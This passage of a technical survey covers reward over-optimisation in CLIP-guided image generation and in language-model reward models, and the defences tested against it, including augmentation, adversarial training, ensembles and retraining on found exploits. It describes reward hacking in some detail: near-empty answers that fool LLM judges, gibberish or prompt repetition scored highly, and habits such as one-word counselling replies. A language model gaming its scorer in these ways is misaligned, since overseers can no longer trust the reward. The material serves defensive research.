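Crowson and colleagues ran 400 rounds of optimisation per image. They used augmented copies of each image because the gradient from a single one was very noisy. Most of what a picture shows survives a crop or a flip, so averaging over the copies keeps the part of the gradient tied to that content and reduces the rest. They acknowledge that a crop can cut out an important object, but report that this caused no trouble in practice. With many crops, a few bad ones have little effect on the average.

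Crowson and colleagues' evidence for each alteration consists of example images. Tilting and stretching led to less clutter and fewer duplicated objects, changes of perspective made the geometry more consistent, and noise separated the foreground from the background. Even with all the alterations, patches of unwanted texture often remained. A texture looks much the same after a crop, a shift or a flip, so there was little reason to expect averaging to remove it. To deal with these patches, they added to the loss a penalty proportional to the average of z².

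Human raters gave the finished system 4.6 out of 5 for how well its images matched their prompts. The best of three competing systems got 3.3, even though the researchers picked the best of five images for each competitor and used the first image from their own system. This is good evidence that the images matched their prompts in people's judgment and not only by CLIP score. However, the comparison covers only twelve prompts, which the researchers chose themselves. It also includes no version without augmentation, so it can't show how much of the success came from averaging.

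### AugCLIP and the dog that stayed a dog

*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) explicitly presented averaging as a defence against exploits. They searched the latent codes of BigGAN, an image generator trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. BigGAN produces mostly realistic pictures, so this search avoids most of the noise that a search over raw pixels finds. They showed that the search could still exploit CLIP, and replaced the plain score with AugCLIP, the average CLIP score over randomly altered copies of the image.

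The alterations are random colour changes, shifts, resizing and cutout, which blanks part of the image. Liu and colleagues expected them to do little harm to the score's accuracy, because CLIP's training images already varied in colour, viewpoint and position.

In one of two case studies, a small, standard attack on a natural photograph sharply raised its plain CLIP score while leaving it almost identical to the eye. AugCLIP withstood the attack, though one-step attacks like this are among the weakest available.

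The other case study is more informative because the search optimised AugCLIP itself. Liu and colleagues started from a BigGAN image of a dog and searched for "A photo of a cat". Maximising the plain CLIP score only changed the dog's colours slightly, yet the score rose as if the search had succeeded. Maximising AugCLIP soon turned the dog into a white cat and raised the plain CLIP score by about as much. An image of a cat was therefore about as good a solution under the plain score, but maximising that score directly led to an exploit closer to the original dog.

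This is a single example, but the paper also reports results for 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The test gives a model an image with its true caption and 99 unrelated ones, and counts how often the model ranks the true caption highest. Liu and colleagues ran the test with CLIP and with an older retrieval model that their search had not used.

| Images | True caption ranked first by CLIP | True caption ranked first by the older model |
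|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| DM-GAN, trained against the older model | 65.5% | 91.9% |
| BigSleep, optimised against CLIP | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream, optimised against AugCLIP | 98.5% | 66.1% |

DM-GAN and BigSleep each beat real photographs on the scorer they were tuned to, but do much worse than photographs on the other. This is over-optimisation, measured with a second scorer instead of human judgement. FuseDream has the highest CLIP score of all, but is only 2.5 points below real photographs on the older scorer.

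The difference between BigSleep and FuseDream can't all be attributed to AugCLIP, because FuseDream also draws 10,000 random starting points, keeps up to 15 of the best, and searches over mixtures of them. The paper gives no figures for the full system with plain CLIP in place of AugCLIP. FuseDream's 98.5% is also hard to interpret. It may reflect some remaining exploitation of the scorer, but an image generated from a caption can also match it more literally than a photograph captioned afterwards.

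### Coarse structure as well as altered copies

A generator such as BigGAN can't easily produce noise, which hides part of the problem. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, returned to raw pixels and tested what else the search needs to produce a recognisable picture. At each step they used 32 copies of the image, altered with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and random pixel noise, and they found both alterations crucial.

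Altered copies of the image and several CLIP models weren't enough, however. In an example with three images, plain ascent gave the usual noise, and adding both methods gave some structure but no coherent picture. The image looked natural only when Fort and Whitaker also changed how they represented it.

They wrote the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to the full 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at the same time:

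image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(P_r) ),

where P_r is the layer with r × r pixels and tanh keeps the colours within range. Any image is still possible, noise included, but the search now reaches smooth images faster. Each pixel of the 56 × 56 layer, for example, covers about 16 pixels of the full image, and its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. If all 16 should become brighter, the gradients add up and the coarse pixel moves quickly. If half should become brighter and half darker, as in fine noise, they cancel and it stays put.

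The altered copies weaken patterns that depend on exact position, while the layers favour patterns that are smooth over large areas. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the layers work so well. Their evidence for image quality is mostly visual, and they report no human ratings or scores from an independent model for these comparisons. They did check that the power spectrum of a generated image, which measures how much fine and coarse detail it contains, followed the pattern typical of natural photographs.

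Despite all these measures, the search still tended to write the words of the prompt on the image, which CLIP scores highly. A word remains legible after a small shift or some noise, it doesn't need fine detail, and all the CLIP models can recognise it. Fort and Whitaker suppressed the writing by adding a second text to the objective, "Optical Character Recognition", with a negative weight, so that images resembling that text scored lower. They did the same with "multiple exposure" to stop several pictures from piling up in one image. In both cases someone first had to notice the exploit and find a phrase to describe it.

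### Training the scorer on altered images

Croce and colleagues changed CLIP itself, using adversarial training. One of the two methods they used needs no labels. For each training image x, it looks for the small change δ that moves the image's vector furthest from where the original CLIP puts it, and trains the new network f to reduce that distance:

minimise over f: the largest value of ‖f_original(x) − f(x + δ)‖², with no colour value changed by more than 4/255.

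The new network learns to give almost the same vector to all images that look the same to a person. The other method does something similar with labelled images.

When Croce and colleagues searched for images matching a text, the robust models gave recognisable subjects without any averaging, while ordinary CLIP gave noise. They then repeated the search, averaging over 32 copies of the image at each step, altered by colour changes, shifts and cutout. This time ordinary CLIP also gave interpretable images, but the robust models' images were still better, with much less fine-grained noise. Averaging thus removed most of the faults a person would notice but left some of the fine detail wrong, although the comparison rests on the researchers' own reading of example images.

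The reconstruction test evaluated adversarial training alone, without averaging. Croce and colleagues reconstructed the 100 photographs with several models and scored every reconstruction with every model. In the table, "robust CLIP" is the version trained without labels, and a score of 1 means a perfect match with the original photograph.

| Reconstructed with | Rated by CLIP | Rated by robust CLIP | Rated by DINO | Rated by robust DINO |
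|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Robust DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Each model gives its own reconstructions a nearly perfect rating, so that rating is useless as a check, and ratings from other models are far more useful. DINO's rating rises from 0.07 for CLIP's reconstructions to 0.43 for robust CLIP's, and CLIP's rating of DINO's reconstructions doubles when DINO is made robust. Even the best of these images fall short of a perfect match, partly because a vector of 640 numbers can't hold every detail of a photograph, however good the scorer is.

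### Several image models at once

CLIP and DINO give low ratings to each other's reconstructions, so combining them should help when the search targets only one of them. An image tuned to fool CLIP alone gets 0.99 from CLIP and 0.07 from DINO, so their average would be only 0.53 and their minimum 0.07. But once engineers put both models into the scorer, the search can look for an image that fools both.

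Fort and Whitaker optimised against an ensemble by averaging the gradients of three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. They report that this improved the images only marginally and that a single model was enough. They judged quality by eye and did not measure it, but a small improvement is what one would expect from such similar models. All three have the same architecture and learned the same task, but their training data differ. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the three would be equivalent to only 1.15 independent scorers. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the number, since Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models made particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason.

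DreamSim, a scorer that predicts which images people find similar, uses a more varied ensemble of two CLIP models and a DINO model. It joins their vectors into one. If the three parts have equal magnitude, the similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the members' similarities. Croce and colleagues tested whether DreamSim agreed with people about which of two images was more like a third. They then altered the third image by at most 4/255 per colour value to make the scorer choose wrongly. The attack on the ensemble had access to all three members.

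| Scorer | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP member | 95.4% | 1.8% |
| CLIP member | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| DINO member | 94.5% | 3.6% |
| All three combined | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| One adversarially trained CLIP, not tuned for this task | 92.3% | 81.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the attack made the ensemble wrong almost every time. Combining the models improved accuracy on ordinary images by about a percentage point but gave no protection against the attack. Under attack, the ensemble did slightly worse than two of its members, though differences this close to zero mean little. The adversarially trained model resisted the attack far better by itself.

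A different way of combining scorers did help in another experiment by Croce and colleagues, which aimed to keep explicit images out of a training set. They paired an existing detector built on ordinary CLIP with one based on robust CLIP, and rejected an image if either detector flagged it. This amounts to using the lower of the two safety scores. An attacker must then fool both detectors with the same image, which is at least as hard as fooling the more robust one alone.

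Under attack, the existing detector caught 28.2% of explicit images and the robust one caught 82.8%. Together they caught at least 91.0%, counting an image as missed if separate attacks fooled both detectors. However, the attack on the existing detector didn't use its final layers. An attack with full access reduced the existing detector's accuracy to zero, so against such an attacker the pair is only sure to catch the 82.8% that the robust detector catches alone.

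The minimum rule also made the pair more likely to reject safe images. It correctly passed 89.6% of ordinary safe images, fewer than either detector alone. When the attack aimed to make safe images look explicit, the pair passed only 9.3%, because fooling either detector was enough. A minimum resists overrating as well as its most robust member does, but an attack can make it underrate an image by fooling only the weakest. Overrating is the greater danger for a scorer that steers a generator, because the search does not target good images with low scores.

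### When the search knows about the defence

Security researchers distinguish attacks on an undefended model from adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Optimising a generator against a defended score is always an adaptive attack. FuseDream, for example, follows the gradient of AugCLIP, the averaged score, from the first step. Attacks on plain CLIP alone therefore don't test a defence against this kind of optimisation.

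Several defences from 2025 and 2026 have been tested in both ways. In these tests, CLIP classifies an image by picking the best-matching label from a list. The attacker changes each colour value in the image by at most 4/255 to make CLIP pick a wrong label, and the defence is meant to recover the right one without retraining.

Plain averaging over augmented views gives an image scorer little protection, even against attacks that aren't designed to defeat it. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) report that undefended CLIP correctly classified 62.6% of unaltered images across 13 datasets, but only 0.1% of attacked ones. Averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies raised accuracy on attacked images to 8.6% overall, with 32.6% on a set of common objects and 0.1% on satellite images.

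The paper's own method, ATAC, flips and rotates the image to make five copies, then computes how each copy's vector differs from the original's. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, which is a sign of an attack, ATAC shifts the image's vector along their average. Accuracy was 80.9% on attacked images and fell by about 2 points on unaltered ones. ATAC took about five times as long to run as plain CLIP.

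That result is suspiciously good, because ATAC classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images (91.8% against 79.4%). Su and Balogh traced this to the attack, which uses the true label to push the image's vector directly away from the right answer, so the direction of the push reveals that answer. When they instead used an attack that pulls the image towards a chosen wrong label, average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%. CLIP-guided generation is closer to this second attack, because it pulls an image towards a given text without using what the image really shows.

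Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy much further. Su and Balogh tested ATAC and an earlier defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), which slightly changes the image to push its vector away from where the attacker left it. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) extended TTC to several altered copies of the image and adjusted the strength of the push to how badly damaged each copy seemed. They tested this method, MAC, on ten datasets, some of which Su and Balogh did not use.

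| Defence | Accuracy when the attack targets plain CLIP | Accuracy when the attack targets the defence |
|---|---|---|
| TTC, six datasets | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC, the same six | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| MAC, ten datasets | 45.2% | 17.5% |

All three lost most of their protection. The figures in the last column are more likely to be too high than too low, because ATAC's and MAC's developers designed the attacks on their own methods, and a better attack could only lower the figures. Su and Balogh also tried an attack on ATAC that avoided triggering the correction. It was less effective and left accuracy at 24.3%, so the result depends heavily on the attacker's strategy.

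These papers do not test two other defences, R-TPT and MTA, against attacks designed for them. R-TPT adjusts the text prompts using many altered copies of the image, and MTA combines the vectors of up to 127 copies. Kim and Um report 36.2% for R-TPT and 29.8% for MTA under their adaptive attack, both higher than MAC's 17.5%. But that attack targeted MAC, so the results are little evidence of how R-TPT and MTA would fare if they were the targets. On the same ten datasets, MTA reached 25.8% when the attack targeted plain CLIP, so combining copies can achieve more than the 8.6% from plain averaging.

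*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, is the subject of a similar dispute. Its method combines several resolutions of an image with several layers of one network to try to achieve robustness. Other researchers published adaptive attacks on this kind of defence, and Fort replied in 2025 that those attacks contained implementation errors. Fort and Whitaker add that adaptive attacks on a strong model of this type often change the image in ways a person can interpret. If that is correct, it matters more for generation than the accuracy figures do, because a search that can raise the score only by drawing something recognisable is working as intended.

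This is also why the poor results under adaptive attack don't contradict the example of the dog that became a cat. An attacker restricted to invisible changes can't turn the dog into a cat, so any success is an exploit. Averaging helps a generator, which can draw a cat, if it makes doing so easier than finding an exploit, even though exploits still exist. The advantage should be greatest under light optimisation and with best-of-n, which never follows the gradient. A long gradient search has more time to find exploits that survive averaging, such as textures and written words.

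Adversarial training has held up better under direct attack, at least on the comparison task. Croce and colleagues attacked one of their robust models for up to 1,000 steps, and the model's agreement with people stayed at 74.3% from 50 steps onwards. An attack that used no gradients found no further errors, which makes it less likely that the first attack was limited only by uninformative gradients. Large enough changes to the images did reduce agreement to zero.

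But the protection may not extend far beyond the training images. Su and Balogh tested three adversarially trained versions of CLIP on their 13 datasets. These models were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small images, whereas Croce and colleagues used the full ImageNet. Su and Balogh's models classified only 4% to 10% of attacked images correctly, and their accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62.6% to between 36% and 47%. Choosing among dozens of labels is harder than choosing between two images, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, an engineer who trains a scorer this way should test it on the kind of images the generator will produce, with and without an attack.

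## Augmenting the training data of text reward models

A photograph can usually keep its label after being shifted or recoloured, but a small edit to a text can change which label is correct. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an answer, and one wrong digit can make a correct solution wrong. Anyone who adds altered text to a reward model's training data therefore has to decide how to label each new example, preferably without paying people to judge it.

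One solution is to alter both answers in a comparison in the same way and assume that the better one stays better. Quotation marks around an answer might justify a lower score, but if both answers have them, the ranking should stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models this way. It applies 28 alterations to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. In RewardBench's maths questions, every correct solution gave its result in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

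Engineers have used four other sources of labels to repair such faults. The sources differ in how much the engineer must know about the fault beforehand.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for robust reward model), made new comparisons without writing any new text. They make a causal argument that a labeller's preference can depend both on how well each answer serves the prompt and on artefacts, which are features of the answers unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. As the length bias in summaries showed, ordinary training data can't always separate the two. If the better answer were always the longer one, a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length would fit the data equally well.

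Moving an answer to a different prompt separates them, because the answer keeps its length and formatting but loses its usefulness. For each prompt, Liu, Xiong and colleagues take its own two answers and four more from two other prompts chosen at random. Six answers form 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, and a simple rule labels the rest:

- In 8 pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and that answer wins.
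- In 6 pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Suppose the longer answer won 80% of the original comparisons. In the 8 mixed pairs, both answers come from the same pool, so the longer one wins about half the time. Over all nine pairs that have a winner, the longer answer now wins (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%. Choosing by length is therefore barely better than guessing.

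The paper offers a proof that this training removes the influence of artefacts entirely, but the added labels don't guarantee that result. A scorer could get every added label right by choosing the answer that belongs to the prompt and declaring a tie when neither does, yet still choose the longer answer when both do. In best-of-n, nearly all candidates belong to the prompt, so such a scorer would keep its length bias where the search can exploit it. Only an experiment can show whether a real network learns this rule.

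Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 700,000 ordinary comparisons. They used it to find augmented examples that it got clearly wrong, then trained a second model on the original data plus those examples, 2.4 million comparisons in all. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suspect that artefacts matter less in maths and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

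The results for the generator are more impressive. The table shows how often its answers beat GPT-4's in AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test, after a statistical correction for answer length. The last row uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of answers. Each pair here consisted of the answers the scorer rated highest and lowest out of five.

| How the scorer was used | Win rate, ordinary model | Win rate, RRM | Length in characters, ordinary model | Length in characters, RRM |
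|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 36.9% | 47.7% | 3,072 | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | 40.5% | 62.8% | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Going from 8 candidates to 64 gained less than 4 points with the ordinary model and 15 points with RRM, so extra search helped much more with the augmented scorer. The shorter answers also suggest that the network did not keep its length bias for answers that belong to the prompt, even though the labels allowed it to. More search never made the answers worse with either scorer, so the experiment doesn't show how far RRM postpones over-optimisation.

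Much of RRM's gain may come from correcting for length alone. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality and targets no other artefact, reached 48.3% after DPO, a gain more than three quarters as large as RRM's. It also scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (8.39 against 8.31).

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also tested RRM on an artefact that the method had no specific information about. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data, then put the same phrase in front of randomly chosen candidates and ran best-of-n. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The method therefore works on artefacts that nobody has named, as long as they don't depend on the prompt. It doesn't protect against flattery, because an answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion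 fits only that user's prompt, so it wins the added comparisons as any relevant answer would.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They had a language model paraphrase the training examples and added a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the scores of an example and its paraphrase. They labelled the paraphrases by assuming that each is as good as the original. They compared this regularised model with a standard one and with one trained with ordinary data augmentation. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench questions, then on the altered ones.

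| Questions | Standard | Data augmentation | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The regularised model loses the least accuracy in every row, partly because its accuracy starts lower. On difficult chat questions, the drop shrinks from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reduction of roughly half. About 4.2 points of this 7.9-point reduction come from lower accuracy on the original questions and 3.6 from higher accuracy on the altered ones; the rest is rounding. On safety questions, the regularised model is less accurate than the standard one even on the altered questions.

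The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. Over the other alterations, which include typos, stray punctuation and misleading comments in code, the average drop on chat questions shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. On difficult chat questions, the model improved far more on these unfamiliar alterations than on paraphrases, where the drop shrank only from 6.6 points to 6.4. Wu and colleagues also used the regularised model to improve a generator, and the generator's answers won up to 59% of comparisons with answers obtained using a standard reward model.

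However, the new term gives the model no reason to drop an error that survives rewording, such as a preference for long answers.

A text reward model could also average its scores over several paraphrases of each candidate answer, as AugCLIP does with altered images. None of the three models in the table does this, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging would help as much as retraining, or help further when combined with it. Generating several paraphrases of every candidate would take a lot of compute during reinforcement learning. A good paraphraser might also improve a clumsy answer, which would make the average score too high for the original.

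### Answers with no content

Some constructed answers can't be good, so it is safe to label them as bad. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines language models that check whether a generator's answer matches a known correct one. Such judges often serve as the scorer in reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Many of them accept certain very short responses that contain no answer. A generator that finds one of these responses can get full reward on many questions without solving any.

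The defence adds empty or truncated answers to the training data, marked as wrong. These examples need no human labelling, because a solution cut off before it reaches a result is known to be incomplete. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, resist being fooled by such answers and remain accurate on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version got 95.2% and 86.8% of decisions right on two sets of questions with checkable answers, more than GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or any of the open models in the comparison. The method is cheap and effective, but it repairs one fault, which the engineers first had to discover.

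### A generator that looks for errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the discovery. Their method, Adv-RM, needs the reward model under attack, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a separate generator to maximise R₁ − λR₂, with a large penalty whenever R₁ falls below the average score of ordinary answers to that prompt.
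2. A filter keeps only answers for which R₁ − λR₂ is nearly two standard deviations above its usual value.
3. Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a new comparison. The preferred half is an ordinary answer that R₁ rates above average.
4. The engineers add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 8, an answer that both models score at 2 gives the attacker a reward of 2 − 16 = −14, while an answer that R₁ scores at 2 and R₂ scores at −1 gives it 2 + 8 = 10. The attacker therefore gets the most reward for answers that R₁ scores high and R₂ scores very low, with R₂'s low score taking the place of a human label.

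Bukharin and colleagues tested this substitute in a simulation with a gold reward model. The gap between the two models' scores was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement therefore detects gross errors well but small differences in quality poorly.

One leading reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Four people compared 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. On the three models, they agreed that the attacker's highly scored answer was the worse one in 79% to 100% of cases. Exploits seldom transferred from one model to another, but this is limited evidence in favour of ensembles. The attacker was rewarded for finding answers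 that a second model scored poorly, so the method favours exploits that don't transfer.

To test the repaired scorers, Bukharin and colleagues used them to train generators in the ordinary way. They compared Adv-RM with a standard reward model, RRM, and two ensembles. One ensemble used its members' mean score, and the other subtracted a multiple of their standard deviation from the mean. In the simulation, Adv-RM's gold scores were at least as good as every alternative's. Its peak score was only slightly higher, and its main advantage was that quality declined little after the peak.

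With real preference data, the generator trained on Adv-RM stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the one trained on a standard reward model. The training curves also show Adv-RM as more stable than both ensembles and RRM, a strong competitor, but the paper gives no ratio for these comparisons.

Two rounds of Adv-RM also took three times as much computation as ordinary training, 672 GPU-hours against 224. Of the 224, training one 8-billion-parameter reward model took 32 and training a generator took 192. At those rates, training five reward models and one generator would take 352 GPU-hours, plus the time to score every answer five times. An ensemble therefore needs less computation than Adv-RM, although it was the weaker defence in these tests.

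### Retraining on discovered exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result. Their reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences among replies to people seeking counselling. They trained a 35-billion-parameter generator against it for 200 steps and measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which language models play the patient and grade the conversation from 1 to 6. The MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39, while the reward model's score kept climbing.

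Their main method does not change the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the generator's replies and lists any bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then checks every reply for these habits, and each one it finds lowers the reply's reward by half a point. With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at about 3.84. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded MindEval, but two other graders confirmed the advantage.

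The list had 20 habits, such as asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length and explaining the science behind a simple exercise. Baldo and colleagues then asked whether a better reward model would have made the penalties unnecessary. They built about 15,000 comparisons from replies the generator had written during training. In each, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and scored in the top quarter on the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 comparisons, trained a new reward model and trained a generator against it. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept going up.

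The paper describes the exploits of the new reward model as mostly different from the old ones, but its lists only partly support this. At least six of the 15 habits in the second list closely resemble habits in the first, including asking several questions at once, which has the same name in both. Augmentation therefore failed to remove some of the targeted errors, and the generator found others that the new examples didn't cover.

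The second list of exploits includes one-word replies such as "Night.", which end a conversation without any warmth. This new exploit may be a side effect of the added comparisons. Most of the original habits made replies too long, so the comparisons probably taught the scorer to favour brevity.

Comparing single replies can't reveal some of these problems. Under the original reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, so a labeller would have no reason to reject it. The problem is the repetition, which a scorer can't detect when it is given one reply at a time. In a separate experiment, Baldo and colleagues gave the original reward model the generator's earlier replies in the same conversation, but quality still declined.

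Accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost the same for the old reward model (78.5%) and the new one (78.6%). Adv-RM's accuracy on RewardBench was also close to a standard model's (84.0% against 83.3%), yet Adv-RM allowed much longer training. Ordinary test accuracy is thus a poor way to find out whether augmentation has worked.

### Editing the reward head

An engineer who already has examples of an exploit can also use them without retraining. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long vector h and computes the score as w · h, where w is a fixed vector called the reward head. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit w directly. For each of a model's three or four worst faults, they collect pairs in which the model prefers the flawed answer, and average the difference between the two vectors h. This gives the direction in which the fault moves h. They then subtract from w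 its component in the space that these directions span, multiplied by a strength α:

new w = w − αPw,

where P is the projection onto that space. If v is any direction in the space, the new score for moving along v is (1 − α) times the old one. Suppose fabricated legal citations used to add 2 points along such a direction. With α = 1 they add nothing, and with α = 1.25 they cost half a point.

Liu, Bo and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on augmented data for eight reward models. Their benchmark pairs good answers with flawed ones that look equally polished, and many of the pairs are about law. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the good answer, averaged over the eight models. The fine-tuned column uses the version with more general data.

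| Type of flaw | Original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst faults, which the edit targeted | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| All other faults | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Polished writing that hides errors (included in the row above) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 78.7% |

Editing was much better than fine-tuning at removing the targeted faults, by 13.7 points according to the paper's text or 16.6 as implied by its table. The paper also claims that editing improved performance on the other faults for all eight models, but its detailed results show a decline for three of them. Fine-tuning improved performance on those faults for all eight.

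The last row is the fairest test of unforeseen errors, because neither method had seen examples of that kind. Fine-tuning gained about one point and editing lost about one. These changes are small, but they suggest that editing repairs a narrower range of errors. However, editing helped more than fine-tuning on answers that drifted off topic, which neither method had seen either.

However, this is a weak test of augmentation. Fine-tuning used only 157 examples of exploits and froze the reward head, the part that editing changes. Liu, Bo and colleagues also didn't train a generator against any of the repaired models, so they haven't shown that either repair delays over-optimisation.

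### Errors nobody foresaw

Augmentation can reduce errors that its designer did not anticipate. RRM reduced the influence of a planted phrase that its labelling rule does not mention, and training on paraphrases made a scorer more resistant to typos. But the designer still has to choose a rule for labelling new examples, and that rule limits what a model can learn from them. A model learns nothing about flattery from comparisons with borrowed answers, or about complete but mistaken answers from truncated ones.

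Adv-RM is the best answer to the objection. Its search found that a leading reward model would reward gibberish, without anyone having to suspect this beforehand. Retraining on the search's findings also helped against ordinary reinforcement learning, which could have found different exploits. Adv-RM searches again after each retraining, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, on exploits of the old model. Several rounds might have produced a more robust counselling scorer.

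More rounds may not be enough, though. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two because their attack no longer succeeded, but a different attack might still have found exploits. Adding many more than 1,000 of the attack's examples made the trained generator worse, possibly because the examples were too alike. The faults in the counselling replies are also much subtler than gibberish, so a second reward model is less likely to give them the very low scores that Adv-RM relies on.

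The most serious gap, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacker is not rewarded for producing answers that both reward models overrate. In the example with λ = 8, such an answer received a reward of −14, which steers the search away from errors that the two models share.

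## Reward-model ensembles tested against a simulated true reward

Ensembling trains several scorers on the same unaltered comparisons. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether this reduces over-optimisation in language models. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' gold-model simulation with open models.

### Five scorers and a gold model

The gold model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences by the developers of AlpacaFarm, a public test bed of everyday instructions. The generator has 1.4 billion parameters, and the scorers have 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The generator wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers also made a noisy version of the data by flipping 25% of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at least that much.

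Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the reward head and the order of the training examples. On unseen comparisons, the reward models picked the preferred answer 60% to 75% of the time.

For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours, but one batch was enough for the whole curve. Sort the N answers to a prompt from lowest to highest proxy score. The answer in position i wins a random draw of n answers if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which has probability

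C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score for any n. At n = 12,500, only the top answer to each prompt counts, and the KL divergence is about 8.4 nats.

### Averaging does most of the work in best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter scorers, all three aggregation rules beat the average single scorer. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance-penalised mean showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the plain mean over-optimised with noisy labels.

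Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to observe with best-of-n at this scale, even for single scorers, so the clean-label result provides little evidence about it and the noisy-label result is the better test. The percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because a percentage of a gold score depends on where the score's zero lies. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen answer had a higher gold score than a single scorer's 57.8% of the time using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance-penalised mean. These differences between the rules are smaller than the variation between single scorers.

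The table gives these win rates for the smallest and largest scorers, again with noisy labels. A rate of 50% would mean no benefit.

| Scorer size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance-penalised | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, plain averaging gets most of the available benefit. In reinforcement learning, penalising disagreement adds 7 or 8 points.

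### Reinforcement learning finds the disagreements

Coste and colleagues trained the generator for 3,000 steps with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes many small updates. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, and the generator then improved much less. With noisy labels, the final gold score was highest at a weight of 0.01 for single scorers and the conservative rules, and at 0.1 for the plain mean.

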